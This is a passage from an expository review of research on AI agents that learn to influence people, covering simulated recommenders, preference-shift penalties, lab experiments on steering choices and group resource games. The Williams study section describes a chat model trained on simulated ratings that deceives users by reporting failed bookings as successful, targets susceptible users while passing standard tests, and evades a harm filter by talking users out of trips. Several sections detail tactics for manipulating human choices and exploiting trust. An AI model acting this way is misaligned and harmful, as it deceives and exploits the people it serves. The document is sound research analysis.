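The developer can also keep the agent close to the data by penalising the new policy more the further it moves from the old one. The survey of model-based methods supports this with a second form of the simulation lemma, in which the error depends on how wrong the model is on the recorded data and how far apart the two policies are. In the reminder example, a penalty that held the app to one reminder every third day would nearly double the responses, from 0.069 to 0.129 a day, but it would rule out the best schedule, which gets 0.147. A penalty strong enough to be safe may rule out most of the improvement the developer hoped for.

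Shortening the simulated episodes limits how far errors can accumulate. According to the same survey, some researchers therefore simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Chen and colleagues found that none of their models of simulated robots produced a reasonable policy over 1,000 steps, so they used 10 to 40 steps instead. But unless the agent also has a good estimate of what happens later, short episodes hide slow adaptation, just as a short pilot of the reminder app would.

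The most direct remedy is to run the new policy on real people, refit the simulator to their behaviour, and train again. The new data come from the states the policy actually reaches and reflect any change in how people respond to it. After a few weeks of daily reminders, the decline would be obvious. The old weekly records show how well people recover after six days of rest, so a model of the right form could use both datasets to estimate the rates of decline and recovery.

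Repeated refitting exposes real people to each faulty policy until the developer notices. It is also a form of the retraining loop described earlier, so it can settle on a policy that is stable but not the best. Collecting more varied data from the start avoids some of these problems. If the app had tossed a coin each day to decide whether to send a reminder, instead of sending one weekly, the records would have included both reminders in quick succession and breaks of several days. The app would also have received 6.67 responses in 50 days instead of 3.87. In this example the random policy is also better for the user, but random choices would be much harder to justify if the action were a dose of medicine.

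## Studies run entirely in simulation

In theory, an agent can gain reward by changing people. Researchers use simulations to test whether ordinary learning algorithms find such strategies. They can also simulate years of feedback between an agent and a user, then rerun the same period without the agent for comparison, which is impossible with a real person.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

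Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to get more engagement later. A policy *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for every click. A "strong left" user clicks left-wing items with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. The recommender observes only how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks resulted. Each right-wing item recommended to a left-wing user multiplies that user's probability of clicking left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than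 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they call their version greatly simplified.

They trained a Q-learning agent on five users whose politics ranged from strong left to strong right. For about the first quarter of the run, the agent recommended centrist and left-wing items to left-wing users, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing items, although these got few clicks. In the second half it returned to left-wing items, which these users now clicked more often. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule does not affect, got items that matched their initial preferences.

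A short calculation shows why the detour increases clicks. Recommending only left-wing items to the strong left user yields 12 clicks on average. If every right-wing item raises the left-wing click probability by 10%, seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones yield about 18. If the increase is less than about 2.6% per item, the detour loses clicks, so whether tampering increases clicks depends on a number that the researchers chose.

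In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, tampering had only a small advantage. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the run, and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Repeated training still led to tampering because they deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, however slight its advantage. Large platforms use deep networks, which have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy that earns almost as much.

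### Preference shifts and a penalty against them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated more elaborate users and tested a safeguard. The simulation represents each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, initially near 130°. Users tend to pick items that match their preferences, and their preferences then shift towards ones that the content they expect to see would better satisfy. The rule for this shift comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users whose preferences lie near 80°, and especially near 270°, choose more predictably, so a recommender gets more engagement from them.

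The recommenders learned by a standard deep reinforcement learning method. Some maximised engagement over the whole run, while "myopic" ones maximised only the immediate reward. The penalised versions maximised the sum of three scores, which rated the chosen items by the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

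| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into a narrow range of preferences. What they consumed had no value when judged by their original preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less far. The penalty kept long-horizon users much closer to their initial and natural preferences but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. The penalised recommender's sum was high partly because it was trained to maximise that sum.

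These recommenders were trained on the "true" simulated users, which would correspond to experimenting on the public. Carroll and colleagues therefore also fitted a neural network to 7,500 recorded sequences of lists and choices, and trained new recommenders on that network. When tested on the true users, the new penalised recommender had a total score of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The fitted network had predicted 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly, but it predicted more than twice the true score for the unpenalised, manipulative recommender, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

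### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users over repeated rounds of conversation and training. The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, politics, and bookings that failed in ways the user could not see.

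When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the assistant began within a few rounds to encourage harmful habits, agree with extreme political views and report failed bookings as successful. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and only a few reward encouragement of a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful habits and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently from the original model.

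These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the assistant mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The short horizon did not prevent this. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The safeguards the researchers tried worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the data with another language model helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped inventing successful bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

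### Whether loops narrow what people consume

Retraining alone can also create a feedback loop. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested eight recommenders over two simulated years, retraining them every month. The simulation started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated person follows the recommender with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*. Otherwise the person chooses alone from a set of items, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the person's own favourites and 20% are unfamiliar.

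They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if concentrated on a few. At the end of the two years, individual consumption was more even at higher adoption rates, clearly for music and less consistently for shopping. But at any given adoption rate, consumption became less even over time. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, concluded that the loop increases individual diversity, but the 2026 paper calls such increases illusory.

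That conclusion seems too strong. Comparing the same people at the same date with and without a recommender isolates its effect, and this comparison mostly shows more even individual consumption with the recommender. The decline over time occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. The measure itself may contribute. Suppose a shopper alternates between buying coffee and buying something new. The Gini coefficient of their purchase history is 0 after two purchases, 0.41 after 20 and 0.48 after 100, although their habits never change.

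A lower coefficient does not always mean exploration either. With one recommender, SpectralCF, listeners mainly spread their attention more evenly over music they already knew.

The shopping results are clearer for the population as a whole. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. Music consumption changed much less, and ItemKNN, which recommends items that often occur alongside a user's past choices, directed some listeners to niche music. A feedback loop can therefore broaden what each person consumes while making different people's consumption more alike, and the size of both effects depends on the recommender and the catalogue.

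Models of opinion also give conflicting results. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues in which the recommender could offer only articles from the two extremes of a topic, and opinions became more extreme. Davidson and Ye's recommender can choose from a range of positions. It polarised populations that started out neutral but did not further polarise those that were already divided, and promoting viral content reduced polarisation. This last result may reflect the same process as the shopping result. Showing everyone the same popular items makes people more alike, which reduces both polarisation and variety.

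### Users who resist and users who form habits

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) simulated one user who lowers their probability of clicking whenever their opinion ends up further from their original one than a set limit. Opinions range from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their neighbours' opinions and the recommended item. If the user ignores the recommendation, the average leaves out the item. They prove that the probability of clicking falls to zero if the platform keeps recommending the same item and constant clicking would push the user past the limit. The platform then influences the user only through the neighbours.

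Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.1 for the neighbours and 0.5 for the item. Everyone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends 1. People who always click settle at 0.11, while a user who has stopped clicking settles at −0.78. Under the same formula, a single click would move that user from −0.78 to 0.11, and ignoring the next item would move them straight back. People whose opinions have more inertia would find the influence harder to undo. The user's click probability can also only fall, so a user who repeatedly crosses the limit must eventually withdraw.

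The platform in this model is simple too. It either repeats one item or mostly shows whichever item has had the highest click rate among 100 users, 99 of whom click on everything. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a user would fare against an agent that learned to anticipate resistance.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), the recommender and the simulated user both learn. The user values each action at *βQ*_plan + (1 − *β*)*Q*_habit. The habit term comes from past rewards, and the planning term from the user's model of what each action leads to. A brief visit to social media can turn into a long session with harmful aftereffects. One recommender only maximises engagement, while another adds a second module that gains reward when the user avoids content and loses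 reward when a session runs long. Each setting ran 200 times for 100,000 steps.

With the engagement-maximising recommender, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted, which the study defines as choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users left over time. Updating both modules after every interaction made moderate use more stable. The paper gives few figures for these results, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

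In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the model to run 900 simulations per setting. Simulated users who relied more on planning were less likely to become addicted. But when the researchers hid the healthy state from the users' model of the world, many more became addicted, including those who gave planning and habit equal weight. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) replaces hand-written users with a trained simulator of video viewers and tests whether more varied recommendations reduce addiction. But it measures addiction with its own theoretical model, so its conclusions still depend on that model being right.

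### Circularity, and what the simulations can still show

Agents still found high-reward strategies when researchers changed the algorithm or the users' profiles. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised four users it had not been trained on. Williams and colleagues got similar harmful behaviour from Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their assistant still targeted susceptible users when those users were no longer described as gullible.

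The effects on simulated users were much less stable. The same engagement-maximising recommender either made users addicted or drove them away, depending on how addictive the content was. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing only the rule simulated users follow when choosing significantly altered the predicted diversity. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test the opposite of their polarisation rule. If right-wing items made left-wing users more moderate, recommending them would reduce clicks both immediately and later, so the recommender would no longer have an incentive to do it.

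Critics call these studies circular because the researchers write a rule that rewards influence and then report that the agent uses influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. Such a study can show that an incentive exists under stated assumptions and that a particular algorithm can find it, but not how large the effect would be in people, because the researchers chose the strength of the effect in the simulation themselves.

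The result is not entirely built in, though, because a learner may never act on an incentive that is present, as the experiments on hidden incentives showed. Nobody programmed the recommender to identify, polarise and then satisfy users. The assistant that Williams and colleagues started from almost always behaved well and found new replies only through random variation, so it could have missed the harmful ones. They also argue that their simulated users need not be typical, because the result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. This makes the assumption easier to accept, but real users may not reveal their weaknesses as clearly as a written character description does.

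Simulations are also cheap, and researchers can vary one rule at a time. Carroll and colleagues add that researchers can know a user's true preferences only in a simulation, and they needed those preferences to check their estimates. The strongest practical argument for simulation is that researchers can test safeguards without manipulating real people. To measure how much manipulation a penalty prevents, they must also run the agent without the penalty, which would mean manipulating some of the users. Williams and colleagues give both cost and ethics as reasons for not using real users.

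Developers have good reason not to rely on a safeguard that fails in simulation, such as the filter that led the booking assistant to discourage trips, even if the simulated users are crude. Success in simulation is weaker evidence. For example, the preference-shift penalty worked on simulated users whose tastes changed according to one economic theory, but it might miss kinds of change the theory leaves out.

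## Laboratory experiments on steering one person's choices

An agent that has learned to steer a simulated user may still fail with a real one. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* by training agents entirely on behavioural clones and then running them with new people in three short online tasks.

### From a clone to real people

For each task, the researchers first trained a clone, a small recurrent network, on records of people playing under ordinary conditions. They then froze the clone, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to steer it, and ran the agent with new participants. In the two tasks where the agent responded to each person, the clone took in the participant's choices and rewards instead of making choices itself, and its internal state gave the agent a running summary of that person's history.

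In the first task, a person chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen. Each choice produces either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before every choice, the agent decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay, and the person sees only the result for the chosen square. The agent earns a reward each time the person picks the *target*, a square the researchers selected in advance.

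The agent could easily win by rewarding only the target square, so the rules require each square to carry exactly 25 rewards. The agent can't delay the rewards on other squares indefinitely, because once a square has as many unused rewards as there are trials left, that square carries a reward on every remaining trial.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the clone on published data from 484 people and tested the agent on 157 others. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The clone had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the effect above 50% carried over to real people. The researchers suggest that the effect was smaller in people because the two groups of participants may have differed. Selection may also have contributed, because they trained 18 versions of the agent, evaluated each at nine stages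 of training, and kept the one that scored best against the clone, which favours policies that exploit the clone's mistakes.

The agent succeeded mainly by controlling which rewards people saw, because a reward stayed hidden if the person chose the other square. If a person has a 90% chance of picking the target next, a reward on the other square has a 10% chance of being found. If the agent could place all 50 rewards at such moments, the person would find an average of 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's.

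Simulated games show how the agent created such moments. In one game, it rewarded every choice of the target at first. Once the clone had settled on the target, the agent rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while the clone was choosing the target and couldn't see them. When the clone switched squares, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often. In another game, the clone tended to try the other square, find nothing and return to the target on the next trial. The agent put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

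### The same policies with the wrong user model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent to steer Q-learning, the simple model of human choice described earlier. They trained it on a second clone, fitted to the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners, and then swapped the two agents.

| Agent trained on | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of people | The same clone | 76.4% |
| Clone of people | New people | 70% |
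| Clone of people | Clone of Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Clone of Q-learning | The same clone | 73.8% |
| Clone of Q-learning | Q-learning itself | 73.4% |
| Clone of Q-learning | Clone of people | 58.1% |

The agent trained on Q-learning had only 31% as much effect on the clone of people as the agent trained on that clone. When the clone-trained agent was tested against Q-learning, it had 22% of the effect of the agent trained on Q-learning. Most of the influence therefore came from tactics suited to one kind of learner. Against Q-learning, for example, a few early rewards were enough to keep the probability of choosing the target at 70–80%, and the agent held back the other square's rewards until late in the game.

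The swap test used only clones, not real participants, so the 58.1% is a prediction of how the agent trained on Q-learning would have done with people. The clone of people had overestimated the other agent's success, but that agent had trained on the clone and could exploit its errors. The swapped agent had not trained on it, so its true figure could be higher or lower.

The two-square task comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which had already found a similar dependence in simulation. The 25-reward rule allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ reward schedules that are fixed in advance. A fixed schedule optimised for a Q-learner led it to choose the target 64% of the time. A naive schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, achieved 55%. A schedule optimised for a different model of choice, CATIE, was less effective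 than the naive one, at 53%. Schedules that could adapt to each choice achieved 70% when optimised for the Q-learner and 52% when optimised for CATIE.

However, the most human-like model is not always the best one for training. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, used several models of human behaviour to train simulated robots for motorway driving and for taking objects from people. A model's resemblance to recorded behaviour did not consistently predict how well the robot trained on it performed. In some cases, a robot did better after training on behaviour that differed from the behaviour in the test. The experiments used only simulated people, but the result is a reason to compare user models by the policies they produce, as the swap test does.

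Even a well-chosen clone can fail once an agent starts to use it, because the agent may push people into situations missing from the ordinary records. Dezfouli and colleagues warn of this extrapolation error and used very small networks to limit it. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the two-square task, eight for the second task and three for the third. If a policy still fails with people, they suggest adding the new data, refitting the clone and training again. They conjecture that this will often converge, but did not test it.

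### Causing mistakes and building trust

In the second task, a person had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The agent could change only the order of the shapes and did not see the person's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. It could not put them all there, because people would probably have become alert.

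The 139 people who saw the agent's ordering made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 who saw a random order. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the agent's group later, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the agent's ordering led some people to make that many errors, excluding them would have hidden part of its effect.

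The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the participant, as investor, receives 20 units and sends some amount *x* to the agent. The experimenter triples this amount, and the agent returns an amount *r*. The investor ends the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the agent with 3*x* − *r*. The agent earns more in a round by returning less, but people who get little back tend to invest less in the next round.

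The researchers trained the clone on 232 people whose partner returned random shares. They then used it to train two agents that differed only in their rewards. One maximised its own earnings, and the other minimised the gap between the two players' total earnings. The selfish agent began with high repayments, which encouraged investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 new participants, it earned significantly more than either the random partner or the fair agent. The fair agent, tested on 155 people, produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random partner or the selfish agent.

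The fair agent also had to influence people. If an investor sends fewer than 5 units, the agent ends the round with less than the investor even if it returns nothing, because 3*x* is less than 20 − *x*. So when investments were low in the early rounds, it also made high repayments to build trust. Later it repaid in proportion to what it received. With the same clone and training method, changing only the reward produced one agent that exploited trust and another that used trust to share the gains.

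### Quantitative models against psychological intuition

All these agents relied on a fitted model of the person. Dan and Loewenstein launched the Choice Engineering Competition to test whether such models work better than psychological intuition. Teams submitted reward schedules for the two-square task, either fixed in advance or adapting to each choice. The organisers called it *choice engineering* when a team optimised its schedule with a quantitative model, and *choice architecture* when it relied on qualitative principles, such as the strong effect of first impressions. They tested the entries on 3,521 online participants, giving each person one schedule and assigning more people to the schedules that were doing well.

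Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's press summary, *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used CATIE, a model named after the tendencies it combines (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). The summary reports that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Optimising for CATIE had been worse than a rule of thumb for steering a simulated Q-learner, but it worked very well on people.

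That ranking seems to apply only to the fixed schedules. An adaptive algorithm based on a psychological idea achieved the highest score in the whole competition, with participants choosing the target 69.8% of the time. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm.

The algorithm, RaCaS, is based on the assumption that people like to find and follow regularities. At first, every second click on the target earns a reward. The interval then grows in stages until only every fifth click earns one, and shortens again towards the end. The pattern pauses when the participant tries the other option and resumes when they return to the target. Most of the other option's rewards coincide with the target's, so a participant who is following the pattern will not see them.

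Among fixed schedules, the best intuitive one was at most slightly worse than the best model-based one. Two versions of RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 and by 2 to 7 percentage points (95% confidence intervals), which puts that schedule at about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, by one of the algorithm's designers, reports that the team's own intuitive fixed schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly lower. The press summary could still be right if it compared the CATIE schedule with the intuitive schedules as a group.

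The success of RaCaS doesn't prove that intuition is better than modelling either, because RaCaS could respond to each person and the fixed schedules couldn't. A fairer comparison is with the agent of Dezfouli and colleagues, which was also adaptive and reached 70% in the same task, on the same recruitment platform and for the same pay. The two studies did not randomly assign people between the methods, but their results were almost identical. In a task this simple, two researchers with a good idea about human psychology could match a neural network trained on data from hundreds of people.

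It's unclear whether the regular pattern attracted people. RaCaS also hid rewards, so participants found the target more rewarding per click than the other option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control or ordinary reinforcement. A version that hid as many rewards but rewarded choices of the target at irregular intervals would help settle the question.

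### Predicting who is easy to steer

Some RaCaS participants chose the target almost every time, while others hardly favoured it, a difference the averages hide. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attractor Inversion* that researchers can predict who will be susceptible before any manipulation begins. They fitted networks with only four hidden units to human choices in a two-option task and a go/no-go task. Because the networks are so small, researchers can find their *fixed points*, the values at which a preference would settle if the same event kept recurring.

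One fixed point is the value at which a person's preference settles if they keep choosing an option and never get a reward. It was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when an agent controlled the rewards. If these numbers are log-odds, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. George and colleagues conclude that such agents reshape the whole pattern of a person's decisions, not just individual choices.

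The change in the networks doesn't show that people's way of learning changed. If an agent rewards the target only occasionally, the records will show people often choosing it again after it goes unrewarded. A small network fitted to those records may represent this as a stable preference, even if people would have behaved the same way under any schedule with the same history of rewards.

The evidence that susceptibility can be predicted is its correlation of −0.60 with the baseline fixed point, which would account for 36% of the variation between people. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, as its units suggest, part of this correlation arises simply because the baseline is subtracted to calculate the change. When chance makes a person's baseline estimate too low, the change looks too large. Even if the baseline and later values were unrelated but equally variable, the change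 would correlate with the baseline at −0.71. A convincing test would be to predict the susceptibility of new participants and then measure their choices directly.

George and colleagues also propose detecting manipulation by fitting a small network to each user's records and flagging fixed points outside the normal range. A flag could identify users who deserve a closer look, but it would not prove manipulation, because a user's preference could also shift if one option had become better.

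### What short games for a few cents can show

Participants in the two-square task received 40 cents plus one cent per reward. With RaCaS, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while those who strongly preferred one side found 24.6 and so earned about three cents less. Few people would work hard to avoid losing that amount. The trust game involved more money, since at one cent per unit an investor who never sent anything would keep $2, five times the basic payment. The agents could still influence how much people invested.

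Participants also had no reason to prefer one square over the other, so moving them from 50% to 70% did not require overcoming an existing taste, habit or belief. The researchers did not test whether the preference lasted after the game. The experiments therefore show that an agent can exploit how people learn within a session, but they provide no evidence of a lasting preference shift like those in the simulated recommender studies.

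The agent had unusually complete control. It set the reward for every choice, and the participants did not know that anyone was trying to steer them. A music service, by contrast, can choose which song to offer but cannot control whether the listener enjoys it. The go/no-go agent could only reorder the shapes, and it caused about two extra errors in 350 trials.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of Cohen's *d* = 1.16 for RaCaS, meaning that the average preference was 1.16 standard deviations from an even split. They compare this with a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, which found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The figures are not directly comparable because many nudges are a single fixed change, while RaCaS adjusted the rewards over 100 choices. The researchers regard their result as a lower bound on what such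 algorithms could do, because they had not optimised many details of the design. That is plausible for the two-square task, but they acknowledge that the effect may be weaker in everyday settings.

### Learning to influence people from records alone

An agent can also learn from recorded interactions, without a simulated user. Dezfouli and colleagues mention this option but point out that a simulated user lets researchers study a policy's tactics by running the policy on it. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recorded interactions in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two players cook and deliver soup together.

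They used *conservative Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of action *a* in state *s* from the records. Besides the usual prediction error, training minimises the average of

*α*[log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*_rec)],

where *a*_rec is the action the player actually took and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the estimates for all actions, especially the highest ones, and the second raises the estimate for the recorded action. This discourages the agent from choosing actions that look good only because the data say little about them.

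The agent can still learn tactics that no recorded player used. In one recording, a player might pick up a plate by mistake and put it on a counter. In another, a player might use a nearby plate to serve the soup. Since a plate near the partner often leads to a delivery, the agent learns to value that situation, and then to value putting a plate there.

Hong and colleagues trained an agent on recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game. They changed the rewards after the games were played, for example by doubling the value of soups that the human partner delivered. When tested with ten people, the agent passed plates to its partners, a tactic that never appeared in the recordings. It earned more than agents that imitated the recorded players, and it also outperformed an agent trained in a simulator with artificial partners.

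In a second experiment, soups made only with tomatoes were worth double, and the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. To check whether this agent was just better at cooking, Hong and colleagues paired it and its rivals with a program that always picked up onions. All the agents did about equally well, so the agent's advantage with people probably came from changing what those people did.

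Rewards also rose between the first and last 100 steps of a game, which Hong and colleagues take as further evidence of influence. This evidence is weaker, because soup takes time to prepare and players may improve with practice. Ten participants are also too few to show reliably how much people differ. The agent had information about the bonus while its partner was pursuing the ordinary goal, and in a real kitchen one sentence of explanation could have solved this problem.

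In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose what kind of AI assistance to give a person deciding which exercise to prescribe. The options included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. They first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of assistance to measure the effect of each kind. They then used these data to train some policies to improve the accuracy of people's decisions and others to improve how much people learned, measured by later questions that people answered without AI help.

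In two experiments, with 316 and 964 new participants, the policies trained for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. The policy trained to improve learning did so significantly more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who do not particularly enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the available kinds of assistance limited what this policy could achieve, since researchers know of few that reliably help people learn.

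## Laboratory experiments on groups of people

An agent that interacts with a group affects how its members treat one another as well as how they respond to the agent. A simulated group has to reproduce both effects, and an error in modelling one player can change what all the others do. Researchers at Google DeepMind have still trained several agents entirely on simulated groups, then tested them with real groups in games where people decide how much to give each other.

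### A pool that four people can exhaust

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a game in which four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round the agent offers every player part of the pool. A player returns any amount from nothing to the whole offer and keeps the rest, called the *surplus*, which counts towards a cash bonus. Whatever the players return grows by 40%, and the pool can never exceed its starting size:

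next pool = min(200, pool − offers + 1.4 × returns).

An empty pool cannot recover. If the agent always offers the whole pool, the group must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep the pool from shrinking.

Suppose the agent always divides the pool equally and three players return 71% of what they receive. If the fourth player does the same, everyone keeps 14.3 units a round. If the fourth returns nothing, that player keeps 50 units in the first round, and the pool shrinks by a quarter every round. Until round 14, the free rider has still earned more in total than they would have by cooperating. By then, the pool has fallen below 5 units.

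The researchers compared their agent with three simple rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same offer, the proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averages the two. An example screen in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows four players who each receive 50 units. Two return nothing and the others return 14 and 28, so the pool falls to 58.8. The next offers under each rule would be:

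| Rule | To each player who returned 0 | To the player who returned 14 | To the player who returned 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed | 7.4 | 17.2 | 27.0 |
| Proportional | 0 | 19.6 | 39.2 |

The equal rule does not discourage free riding, while the proportional rule punishes it permanently. Under the proportional rule, a player who receives nothing has nothing to return, and so never receives anything again.

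### From four clones to real groups

To build the simulated players, or clones, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games between people. In 303 of them, the offers were random or followed a randomly chosen mixture of the equal and proportional rules. A prototype agent made the offers in the other 234. Each clone received the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool, and predicted, in tenths, how much of the offer its player would return. The researchers kept four clones that did well under the simple rules and badly under random offers, as people had. They then trained the agent to maximise the clones' total surplus over 40 rounds. The agent had a memory, so its offers could depend on the whole game so far.

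In the first experiment, 160 new groups played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups for each of the four ways of allocating the pool. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round. The agent's groups earned about 150% more surplus than groups under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three alternatives.

| | Equal | Mixed | Proportional | Agent |
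|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Games that ended with all four players still receiving offers | 5% | 30% | 0% | about 36% |
| Inequality of total earnings (Gini coefficient) | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because nobody earned much. The agent's advantage was that it both preserved the pool and kept players in the game, although it did not preserve the pool significantly longer than the proportional rule or keep significantly more players in the game than the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule, one player often had to sustain the pool alone. Simulated games suggest that such a player returns more than the pool needs. Because growth beyond 200 units is lost, these excess returns may explain much of the gap in surplus.

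Results varied widely between groups. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen group with the agent earned more than a randomly chosen proportional group about 71% of the time. The analysis excluded every game in which a player dropped out, about a tenth of the total. Players permanently shut out by a rule have little reason to stay, so these exclusions could have affected some rules more than others.

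### What the agent learned, and a rule that copies it

The agent offered nothing to players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was full. To test whether the agent was responding to the pool's size, the researchers misreported that size to it in games with clones. When they understated the size by 90%, the offers became about as unequal as under the proportional rule, and when they overstated it, the offers became more equal.

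Koster and colleagues conclude that generous offers encouraged people to return more. They found that an offer was most closely related to what the player returned in the same round, whereas under the proportional rule it depended on the previous return. Part of the same-round link is automatic, because players cannot return more than they receive. The false-information test is better evidence about the policy, because the researchers changed one input and observed the effect.

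They then wrote a simple rule with the same main features. It divides a share *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns, with *w* = (pool/200)^*k*. In games with clones, *k* = 22 produced the highest surplus. At that value, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Pool | Share divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
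| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
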